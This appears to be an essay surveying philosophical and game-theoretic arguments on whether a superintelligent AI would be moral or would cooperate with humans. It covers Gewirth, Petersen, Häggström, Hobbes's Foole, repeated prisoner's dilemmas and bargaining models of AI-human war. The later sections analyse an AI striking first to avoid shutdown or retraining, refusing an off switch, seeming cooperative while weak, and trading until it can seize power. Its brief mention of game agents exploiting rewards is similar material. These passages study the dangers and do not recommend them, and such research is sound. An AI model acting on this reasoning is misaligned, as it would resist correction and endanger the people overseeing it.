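Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or about who will suffer. His preferences on a Monday can satisfy all four axioms, because a utility function can represent them, with −1 for mild pain on Wednesday and 0 for agony on Tuesday. Parfit still thought these preferences irrational. If Parfit was right, reason rules out some final goals, and it might also rule out making paperclips at the cost of every living thing.

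Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) quotes Bostrom's answer that Parfit's man could be faultless at finding means to his ends, and so highly intelligent, even if he lacks some sensitivity to objective reasons. For safety, this is a good answer, because calling an AI that cares only about paperclips irrational won't make it any worse at getting them.

Petersen replies that the man's instrumental reasoning is faulty too, using an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Street's character Hortense is also indifferent to future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. To get what she wants now, she must plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. Petersen thinks Hortense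 in effect changes her final goals twice a week, and Bostrom himself holds that an agent has reason to prevent such changes.

Hortense's problem is that her goals keep changing, whatever their content. Street also describes a person who is calm about pain on Tuesdays both beforehand and when the day arrives, and Petersen agrees that this person is coherent. An AI that wants paperclips every day is coherent too. Petersen mentions a similar objection to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who defends the Kantian view that a consistent policy for acting is enough to make an agent ethical. Allan Gibbard replied to her that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximize suffering.

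The philosopher and economist John Broome pointed out that we can make any agent's choices fit the axioms by describing the outcomes finely enough, as with the agent that paid to swap its drinks in a circle. He concluded that the axioms, which require only consistency, rule out no choices unless some preferences are irrational in themselves. To call the drink-swapping agent irrational, we have to say that it is irrational to want a different drink every hour.

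The first premise of the critics' argument, that rationality constrains only the pattern of preferences, is therefore too simple, because someone has to decide which differences matter before there is a pattern to test. But this helps only a little in establishing friendly goals. A rule against fussing over the hour at which one drinks coffee requires an agent to ignore a difference, whereas stopping the paperclip AI from choosing the factory plan with a 10% chance of serious harm would take a rule that requires it to *care* about one. Broome's point doesn't supply that rule.

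### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to supply one in 1978. He claimed that anyone who acts for a purpose is logically committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of others. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes to use this argument to put limits on general AI. In outline, it runs:

1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
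2. I count that purpose as good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I could not act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
4. So I must count my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So other agents have a right to theirs, and every agent has this right.

The argument does not depend on the agent's utility function or assume that the agent starts with any moral beliefs. Its first four steps are close to what critics of AI already believe. Kornai points out that freedom and well-being are among the things Bostrom expects almost any agent to seek. Gewirth thus bases his argument for mutual respect on the same needs that lead Bostrom to expect conflict.

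Kornai likes Gewirth's argument because it might give the kind of guarantee that a mathematical proof gives. An AI will never square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its utility function, because mathematicians have proved that this can't be done. Kornai doubts that any physical lock could be as reliable. He puts the safety requirement at no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, while the best physical measurements are good to about 12 digits. He thinks that if someone could turn Gewirth's argument into a proof, it would bind every AI able to follow it.

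Step 5 is the first doubtful step. Suppose that the AI that values only paperclips shares a generator with a village. It can do nothing without electricity, so it accepts the first four steps and wants nobody to cut the cable. Step 5 requires it also to judge that the villagers *ought* to leave the cable alone. But a burglar who needs an unlocked window doesn't conclude that householders have a duty to leave one unlocked. An agent's need for freedom and well-being is greater than the burglar's need, because it needs them whatever it wants to do, but a greater need still doesn't impose a duty on anyone else.

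A defender of Gewirth might reply that if the AI won't say "others ought not to stop me", it must accept "others may stop me", and so give up something it has just called necessary. This reply works against an agent that already sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, but the AI need not do so. It can predict whether the villagers will cut the cable, and post a guard to stop them, without having any opinion about whether they are permitted to cut it.

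Suppose the AI does claim a right. Step 6 then relies on treating like cases alike, which is reasonable enough, because if being an agent gives me the right, other agents must have it too. But perhaps the AI meant only that, given its goals, it has good reason to demand electricity. To be consistent, it must then admit that the villagers also have good reason to demand electricity, but it needn't have any reason to give them some. Two chess players can each see that the other has good reason to protect her king, and neither will help the other do it. So "right" seems to change its meaning during the argument. If it means what an agent has reason to demand, step 5 follows from step 4, but step 6 doesn't protect anyone. Step 6 would protect the villagers if a right were a claim that others must honour, but then step 5 wouldn't follow from step 4.

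Kornai acknowledges that philosophers have not accepted the argument. He quotes E. J. Bond's complaint that it turned wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence", and replies that this is exactly what he hopes to show. He also quotes Kai Nielsen's view that the central claim "just has to be wrong" and that the task is to find where. Kornai wants to settle the matter with a proof that a computer can check, which would at least require its author to choose one meaning of "right" and keep to it.

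#### What Kornai's plan would still need

Producing the proof would be a large job. Gewirth's argument takes up 380 pages, and a skeletal version still runs to 60. Kornai compares it with a 255-page proof in group theory, which took 15 people, many of them part-time, six years to put into a form a computer could check. That proof was already in mathematical language, whereas Gewirth wrote in ordinary English about purposes and rights.

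Even with a proof, an AI would have to recognize that humans are agents. People poison termites and bait hooks with earthworms without considering their freedom, and Kornai asks what would stop an AI from putting us in the same class. He suggests building the ability to recognize agents deep into the machine and making the machine value that ability. That may be sensible, but the protection would then come partly from the designers, not from reason alone. He also suggests trying to prove that any agent ought to have this ability, though he does not yet see how to do so.

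The AI would also have to care about contradicting itself. Hurting people, unlike squaring the circle, is possible, so a proof could show at most that an AI that hurts them is being inconsistent. Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is fairly mild, and that people live with it every time they think "I know I shouldn't, but" and take a slice of cheesecake. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point about argument in general, writing that someone willing to be called irrational can happily keep his old belief.

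Kornai's remedy is a second theorem, which would show that a system of reasoning can prove more than its rivals only if it also proves Gewirth's conclusion. AIs that respected rights would then have an evolutionary advantage and would restrain the others. He calls this speculative. If the plan worked, it would produce something like "first, do no harm", but he accepts that it would not preserve everything humans value.

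### Whether learning a goal means reasoning about it

Petersen suggests that ethics might enter through the way an AI gets its goals. Even "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Nor does it specify whether a clip counts if nobody will ever use it because the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. If a paperclip must have a reasonable chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes, as Bostrom does about complex human values, that the AI would have to learn its final goal.

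This leads to a puzzle, which Petersen traces to Hume, about how an AI could learn its final goal. Learning a goal means correcting it by some standard. If an AI corrects its final goal by the standard of a deeper goal, the deeper one was its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Yet people do seem to learn what they really want. When Scrooge comes to value company over money, we think he has improved and not merely changed.

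Petersen proposes that an agent can fill in a vague goal by looking for coherence among all its goals and beliefs. A goal needs repair if it both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres, or if it calls for clips made from a substance the AI believes does not exist. Coherence can guide such repairs without being a further goal. Petersen thinks that training by reward may involve the same kind of reasoning, at least when the machine has to balance many reward signals.

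Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics. An agent with settled plans has to expect its future selves to cooperate with them. For software, which can copy itself and swap memories, the difference between a future self and a descendant hardly matters, and Bostrom suggests that we might identify such agents by the goals they carry forward. Petersen applies the same idea to the AI's origins. The AI is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so finding out what it wants includes finding out what they wanted, which was useful paperclips. Even a designer who built the AI for revenge would have inherited her goals from other people, and the AI will find no sharp line between her goals and theirs. It will end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

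The argument is weakest where it moves from an AI's successors to its predecessors. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to make sure that its successors want them too, because they will then make more. It has no such reason to adopt the goals of the designers who came before it, who also wanted holidays and clean rivers. It might study the designers to find out what counts as a paperclip and take no interest in anything else they cared about. Coherence doesn't require it to adopt their other goals either, since an agent can coherently believe that villagers want electricity without wanting them to have it.

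Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. Six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have roughly the same chance of all being true, so he can find every step plausible and still expect the argument to fail. He also allows that someone might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, so that the goal of making as many as possible would leave nothing to learn. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

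### Two senses of "intelligence"

The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity has two premises: that superintelligent AI may arrive and escape our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that "intelligence" means different things in the two. The first premise relies on *general* intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds, while the second relies on *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If so, the conclusion does not follow. Müller and Cannon think that if both premises use the word in the same sense, at least one of them is false. They still accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

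The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) spells out the reasoning behind this charge in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human ability in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is one such domain. On this reasoning, a superintelligent machine would reason about ethics better than we do, see that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong, and change its goal. Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

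He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and thinks it sometimes would. But it would judge any new goal by its present one, so an AI that wants paperclips would nearly always keep that goal. In one exception, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip AI and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It also offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive agrees. The captive rewrites its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

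Müller and Cannon also consider a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. It can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, and they ask why it would never work out that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that it can consider this idea and reject it. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the idea is false, and a very intelligent machine will not believe it.

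This objection is incomplete, because Müller and Cannon can reply that they never meant utility for the machine. Häggström recognises this and considers an objective meaning of utility, on which the claim is that killing all humans would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. He says the machine may well agree and proceed anyway, because its goals concern Go and not that total.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence built to make paperclips could not rise above its interest in them. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must have been something like "paperclips, until I find something worthier" all along, rather than simply paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable, narrow final goal, which a Kantian would deny.

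This dispute matters little to whether rationality guarantees friendliness, because the AI that picks the dangerous factory plan does not have to outthink humanity or escape anyone's control.

### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

According to Häggström, moral knowledge could change a machine's goal only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them is moved to act on them. He calls these conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not claim to have refuted it.

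Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned toward *internalism*, the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something brings a motive to do it, while 45% leaned the other way. If the two opinions were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that believers in objective moral truths are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists claim only that the motive arises in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can override it. A machine might not be psychologically normal in the relevant sense.

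Dung grants the strongest form of internalism for the sake of argument, but concludes that it still wouldn't guarantee a friendly AI. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good advice, yet feel no motivation to follow her own advice. Internalists don't deny that she could exist, but they say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. They would say the same of a machine that claims killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. So strong internalism affects only how we describe the machine, and doesn't rule out building it.

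The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more practical reason for hope. He cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to ethically important features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If they do, it might be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a very capable machine without damaging its other abilities. Dung answers that this concerns moral ability, and that a machine might give the best available answer to any question about what it ought to do and still not care about the answer.

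People seem to revise their final goals after thinking about them, so a machine might too. Dung suggests in reply that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers seem to be a counterexample, although one can say that they still want food but want something else more. Dung's better reply is that in reinforcement learning, engineers choose what to reward and the machine becomes good at getting it, so the same method can produce great skill at almost any task. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because this collected points, and becoming skilled did not correct this pointless goal. Dung leaves open whether engineers could choose rewards as freely for a machine able to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. Perhaps only some rewards can produce abilities that broad, in which case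 a machine with those abilities could have only certain goals.

Häggström, crediting Armstrong, describes possibilities between the extremes. An AI's final goal might change as the AI reflects, until it settles. On Bostrom's view it could settle on almost any goal, and on the Tall Order it could settle only on true morality. But there might be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, some good for us and some not. Reflection would then matter a great deal, but designers would still have to choose a starting goal that reflection would turn into one of the good ones.

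### Moral, but not necessarily friendly to humans

Even if a fuller account of reason did make every superintelligence moral, it might still not be friendly. Muehlhauser and Bostrom want designers to make such machines friendly to humans in particular. Boyles and Joaquin (2020) reply in *Why friendly AIs won’t be that friendly* that superintelligent AIs, if they do arise, won't be that friendly in the end, an outlook they consider more natural but bleaker.

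Cox (2015) argues in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation* that a powerful AI may harm us whether or not it is ethical. An AI that is not ethical may harm us out of hostility or indifference, while an ethical one may harm our interests because so many of them are unethical, given how we treat each other and the environment. Kornai similarly worries that AIs could decide, on moral grounds, to do away with everyone except one family and start again, as in the story of Noah.

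Cox's solution is to build a community of ethical AIs while we become much more ethical ourselves. He also wants AIs to follow a "Rainbow Rule", under which they would treat others as those others would like and negotiate when people want incompatible things. An AI that followed this rule would be friendly in a fairly ordinary sense. But Cox expects that people would have to program or teach the rule, and he offers no proof that a rational machine would arrive at it on its own.

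The philosopher David Pearce argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that the right kind of intelligence brings benevolence. He holds that feelings are objective features of the world, so failing to grasp how another creature feels is an intellectual failure. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would feel everyone's pain as its own, so it could not wantonly hurt anyone. A reader objected in a comment that this assumes a machine would understand other minds as humans do, by reusing the equipment it uses to model itself. A machine that modelled us in another way could predict our pain without sharing it. Pearce himself allows that insentient machines could convert the world's matter into something terrible without knowing or caring. He does not count them as full-spectrum intelligences, but excluding them from the definition would not make people any safer.

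Even the benevolent machine Pearce describes would care about all sentient life and not especially about humans. He doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth. It might rearrange a person's matter into a blissful and much more intelligent being. Whether this would help the person or kill them depends on what makes someone the same person, and many people would refuse it if given the choice.

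How humans would fare under a moral AI therefore depends on which morality is true. Gewirth's principle would protect us because we are agents, if the AI saw us as agents. Häggström considers a worse case, which Bostrom had already discussed. If morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence should turn all the matter it can reach into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for this, so we would all die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way and use the other hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. But designers could arrange this only if they could choose the machine's values, and they could not if every sufficiently intelligent machine came to follow moral truth, whatever values it started with.

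## Cooperation because humans can punish and reward

An AI that cares only about paperclips may still have good reason to keep its agreements with people if they can punish it for breaking them or reward it for keeping them. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument of this kind in *Leviathan* (1651), though he was writing about humans.

Hobbes imagines a character, the Foole, who thinks there is no such thing as justice. The Foole argues that since everyone looks after his own survival and contentment, it can't be unreasonable for someone to break a covenant when breaking it benefits him. A covenant is a promise to do one's part of a deal later. The hard case is when the other party has already done his part, as when a buyer has received a horse and must decide whether to pay for it.

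Hobbes answers that the Foole misjudges his prospects. Without a state to protect them, people are not strong or clever enough to survive alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his word and says he thinks this is reasonable will find allies only if they misjudge him, which he cannot count on. Even if he gets away with it, breaking his word can still have been a bad gamble. Hobbes argues much the same about seizing a throne by rebellion. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, others learn from his example to overthrow him.

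This reply assumes that people are roughly equal in power. Hobbes thought they were, because even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. That may not be true of an AI. If it can run its own power stations and repair its own machines, it may need no allies. Or its allies may be other AIs, which need not distrust it for cheating humans, just as shopkeepers need not distrust a farmer for how he treats his chickens. And if an AI could reasonably expect its rebellion to succeed, and could prevent later ones, Hobbes's objections to seizing the throne would not apply to it. His main remedy for broken covenants was a state strong enough to punish anyone, but an AI might be stronger than the state.

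Hume considered a similar imbalance in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined that we lived among rational creatures too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. If a much stronger AI existed, people would be the weak creatures, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no humanity to make it treat them gently.

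### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists can restate the Foole's question as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes an ordinary sale without enforceable contracts as such a game. Suppose an AI owes humans a vaccine design, and they owe it a month of computing time. Each side must choose to deliver or cheat before it knows what the other has done. The first number in each pair is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

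| | Humans deliver | Humans cheat |
|---|---|---|
| AI delivers | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the humans deliver, the AI gets 5 by cheating and 3 by delivering. If they cheat, it gets 1 by cheating and 0 by delivering. The AI gets more by cheating either way, so it cheats. The humans cheat for the same reason, and each side gets 1 when it could have had 3 if both had delivered. For an AI that values only paperclips, these payoffs might stand for thousands of paperclips.

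The result can change if the two sides expect to trade every month. Suppose the humans deliver until the AI cheats, and after that they never deliver again. The AI has to weigh one month's gain against all the later months. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values a gain next month compared with the same gain now. Delivering every month is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

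and cheating from now on is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Delivering is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so the discount factor δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values delivering at 30 and cheating at 14. An AI with a discount factor of 0.4 values delivering at 5 and cheating at about 5.7, so it cheats. The humans' threat is credible because, once the humans expect the AI to cheat, they do better by cheating too.

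Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. If each side expects the other to cheat every month, its best reply is to do the same, so even very patient players may never cooperate.

Now suppose the humans might lose their power to retaliate. Each month they have a 50% chance of keeping it until the next month, and once they lose it they never get it back. After that, the AI can take what it likes regardless of how it behaved before, so those months don't affect its choice. If it cheats now, it gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later month in which the humans can still retaliate. The chance that they still can halves each month, so a discount factor of 0.9 works like one of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. That is below the threshold, so cooperation fails, because the later losses are worth only about 1.6 to the AI, less than the 2 it gains. For this AI to cooperate, the humans would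 need at least a 56% chance of keeping their power from each month to the next.

The failure depends on the loss being permanent. Suppose instead that humans had a 50% chance of being able to retaliate each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. An AI that cheated would then lose an average of 1 in every later month, or 9 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. So patchy enforcement may be enough if the AI expects it to continue, but an AI that expects to outgrow enforcement soon may not be restrained even if it is strict today.

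Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both sides know when trade will end. Suppose they know it will stop after 100 months. In month 100 they have no future trade to lose, so both cheat. Both can foresee that this will happen whatever they do in month 99, so they cheat in month 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their own model requires a game without a fixed number of rounds. With an AI, the important date may come before trade ends. If both sides know the month in which the AI will become too strong to punish, cooperation fails in every earlier month for the same reason.

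Permanent retaliation is also harsh, because one misunderstanding ends cooperation forever. A more forgiving strategy, *tit for tat*, copies the other player's last move. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that this works only if the two sides are similar enough that each can do to the other what was done to it. If an AI shut off a city's water, for example, it is unclear what the equivalent reply would be.

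### Bargaining instead of war

An AI strong enough to fight might demand better terms than an even trade. Goldstein analyses such demands with the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In the model, two sides dispute a stock of resources. They can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys some of it. A deal avoids that loss, so there should be some division that both prefer to war. Goldstein applies the model to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He uses "war" to mean any large, sustained, violent conflict, whether the other side is one machine, many copies or an AI government.

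Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total resources by fighting. War is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the humans, so both sides prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8. The width of this range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from fighting. Goldstein instead assumes that war destroys a fraction of the resources. If that fraction is 20%, the range is 0.56 to 0.76.

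A peaceful deal can still be bad for people. Humans own nearly everything today, and an AI with these prospects would demand at least 60% of it in exchange for peace. A stronger AI would demand more. If it had a 99% chance of winning and fighting would lose it only 0.1% of the total, it would accept no less than 98.9%, leaving at most 1.1% for humanity. People might agree to this because war would be even worse, but their share could be too little to live on. If the AI were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would have no reason to leave them anything. Goldstein excludes AIs that much stronger than humans from his analysis, because bargaining theory doesn't apply when one side is as weak as ants are compared with people.

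#### Hidden information

Even two sides of similar strength may fail to reach a deal, because they may disagree about who would win. Suppose fighting costs each side 0.1 of what is at stake, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9 while the humans put it at 0.5. The AI expects 0.8 from fighting, so it will demand at least that much. The humans expect 0.4, so they will offer the AI at most 0.6, and no split satisfies both. With these costs, a deal is impossible whenever the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than 0.2.

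Talking may not help, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. An AI could prove it was dangerous by revealing the security holes it planned to use, but then people would fix them.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be more common between humans and AIs than between countries. Nobody can work out the chance of winning a war from a benchmark score. Nobody has fought this kind of war before, and chemical weapons may have no effect on software. He also expects people to be overconfident, since many won't believe that a machine could be a party to negotiations.

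#### Shifting power

War can also break out when both sides know everything about each other's strength. Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide this year and another next year. The AI would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.9 chance next year. The winner of a war this year would get both units, and any war costs each side 0.1. If the humans fight this year, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 next year, which leaves them at most 0.2. Even if the AI let them have everything this year, they would get only 1.2 in total, so they attack this year.

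Both sides would do better than in a war if the AI took nothing this year and only 0.6 next year. The humans would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the AI would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But the AI could expect 0.8 from fighting next year, so the humans have no reason to believe a promise to take only 0.6 unless something binds the AI to it. With a smaller jump in the AI's chance of winning, from 0.3 to only 0.4, the humans could get as much as 1.7 by waiting.

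Thucydides thought that Sparta went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that AI will shift power faster than anything in history. AI abilities improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and AIs may learn to improve themselves. An AI that foresaw a human attack would also have a reason to strike first. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting an AI improve itself would weaken humans.

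Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein compares the choice between limited and total war to a *stag hunt*, a game in which each player does best to cooperate only if the other does. If both sides show restraint, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one does, it gets 0 and its enemy gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore rational for a side that expects the other to show it too. Human armies have often coordinated on conspicuous limits, such as a coastline, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or a refusal to use gas. Some of these limits may be hard to apply in a war with AIs, which may have no civilians or cities of their own and may run in data centres inside our cities.

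Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and perhaps giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica. He also favours more trade, which would give both sides more to lose from war.

### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein want to encourage that trade by giving AIs legal rights. Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has a strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, because the AI wastes expensive computing power. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. So the law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. The company also has too little reason to be careful, because it gains from replacing the AI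 while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate.

Threats of punishment do not help in this situation. The AI already expects people to shut it down if they can, and they can't threaten it with anything much worse. An AI that owned property and could pursue its own goals would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that giving AIs rights would make it possible to punish them as well as reward them.

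Humans could start by giving the AI a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. They could still force it to work for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better than before. This brings peace if the payoffs are right. For example, the AI might get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, while the humans get 3,500 if it obeys. But the peace is fragile, because humans must leave the AI more than 1,000 or it will rebel, and must keep more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave it alone. They can do both only if there is more than 4,000 to share. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will respect the right for long, because any concession to it is a loss to them.

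Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. In the exchange of the vaccine design for the month of computing time, if a court makes cheats pay compensation, a side that cheats alone gets 2 instead of 5, and its victim gets 2 instead of 0. Each side then does better by delivering, whatever the other does.

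No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on what both sides would lose if trade stopped. An attack yields a one-time payoff of at most 5,000. Each trade yields 3, so 1,667 trades yield more than an attack.

#### Patience and trust

This calculation values a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But at a discount factor of δ, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.99 the whole series is worth 300, so adding more trades could never bring the total to 5,000.

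How patient the AI must be depends on how often it trades with humans. A yearly discount factor of a little over 0.8 is enough if they trade every day, but the AI must be almost perfectly patient if they trade once a year. The discount factor also has to account for the risk that trade will collapse. Even a perfectly patient AI would do better to attack if it saw more than a 0.06% chance per round that humans would turn on it and leave it with nothing. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, and bigger trades would make peace easier to sustain.

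Salib and Goldstein also say that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, but under their final payoffs it does not, because an AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Their proposal instead turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side does better by cooperating only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Suppose that lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, and that it thinks humans will trade peacefully with probability x. It expects 6,000x from trading and 5,000x + 1,000(1 − x) from attacking, so it will trade only if x is above 0.5. If trade is worth 5,100, the AI must be about 91% confident that humans will trade peacefully, but if trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Law could still help by giving each side a reason to expect peace from the other, and Salib and Goldstein defend it partly on this ground.

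Humans might not keep their side of the arrangement. For example, a government could tax AIs so heavily that their rights became worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that few governments do this to foreign companies or to immigrants who cannot vote, because a government that did would lose the benefits of trade. But they also mention a counterexample, the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned rich merchants and took their property even though this damaged the country's trade.

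Trade seems to promote peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is decent evidence that people fight less when they have trade to lose, but it comes from groups with the same basic needs and similar natural abilities. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that could replace its trading partners with machines.

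#### The balance of power

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of "moderate" power, strong enough to threaten people but not to be sure of defeating them. They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their abilities private, because any of these could upset the balance of power. Yet the contracts they recommend would pay AIs in money and computing power, which also make an AI stronger. An AI could trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win, and then attack.

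Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it sounds, because an AI that wins a war loses everything it would have gained from future trade. This reply works only if people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour and resources became worthless to AIs, the AIs would again do best by seizing what people own.

### When humans can no longer enforce cooperation

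In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) ask what could make cooperation stable with an AI that has become a "subject", a thinking being with its own intentions and norms. They expect such an AI to rebel if people try to control it forever. They would rather reduce control step by step as the AI shows it can cooperate, as parents do with a growing child. They admit this is risky, but they think permanent control is riskier.

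The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig goes further and argues that people should surrender first, provided that the AI has at least a moderate chance of being cooperative. He also thinks that humans and a general AI would face a stag hunt, because for a time each might be able to eliminate the other, and fear could lead them to fight even if both meant well. Mossakowski and Grass find this far too pessimistic. They say that his model gives each side only one move and leaves out the chance to build trust by showing a willingness to cooperate over time. But an AI that is still weak has a reason to look cooperative whatever its goals are, so people may not learn much from its good behaviour in that period about what it will do later.

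Mossakowski and Grass hope for a *Berge equilibrium*, in which each side does whatever is best for the other. In the trade of vaccine designs for computing time, both sides would deliver, because delivering always raises the other's payoff. For this to work, each side must understand what the other wants and believe that the other is trying to help it in return. Cheating must also be detectable and harm the cheat's reputation. Mossakowski and Grass think AI development today meets none of these conditions. Developers cannot read an AI's utility function, AIs have no reason to believe that people are trying to promote their welfare, and an AI has no way to deal with humans who cheat it.

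Even if people met all these conditions, a Berge equilibrium could not explain why an AI that values only paperclips would cooperate, because the equilibrium requires players who already want to help each other.

They also suggest using shared signals to coordinate, an idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann. At a crossroads, each driver does best by obeying the traffic light if the others obey it. A constitution that humans and AIs had negotiated publicly might work similarly. Such a signal could help in a stag hunt, because it gives both sides a reason to expect restraint. It would not help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where a player does better by cheating whatever the signal recommends.

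Mossakowski and Grass accept that once general AI surpasses human abilities, people "cannot enforce an equilibrium any longer". Rival AIs might still restrain one another by competing for people, as in Thompson's model, but only if they want something that people provide. Mossakowski and Grass hope for AIs that would follow their own norms even when breaking them would benefit them more. Such an AI would cooperate because of a lasting disposition, of the kind that Fox and Shulman distinguished from instrumental motives, rather than because of the calculation about allies and punishments used to answer the Foole. People would have to help it develop that disposition while they could still influence it.

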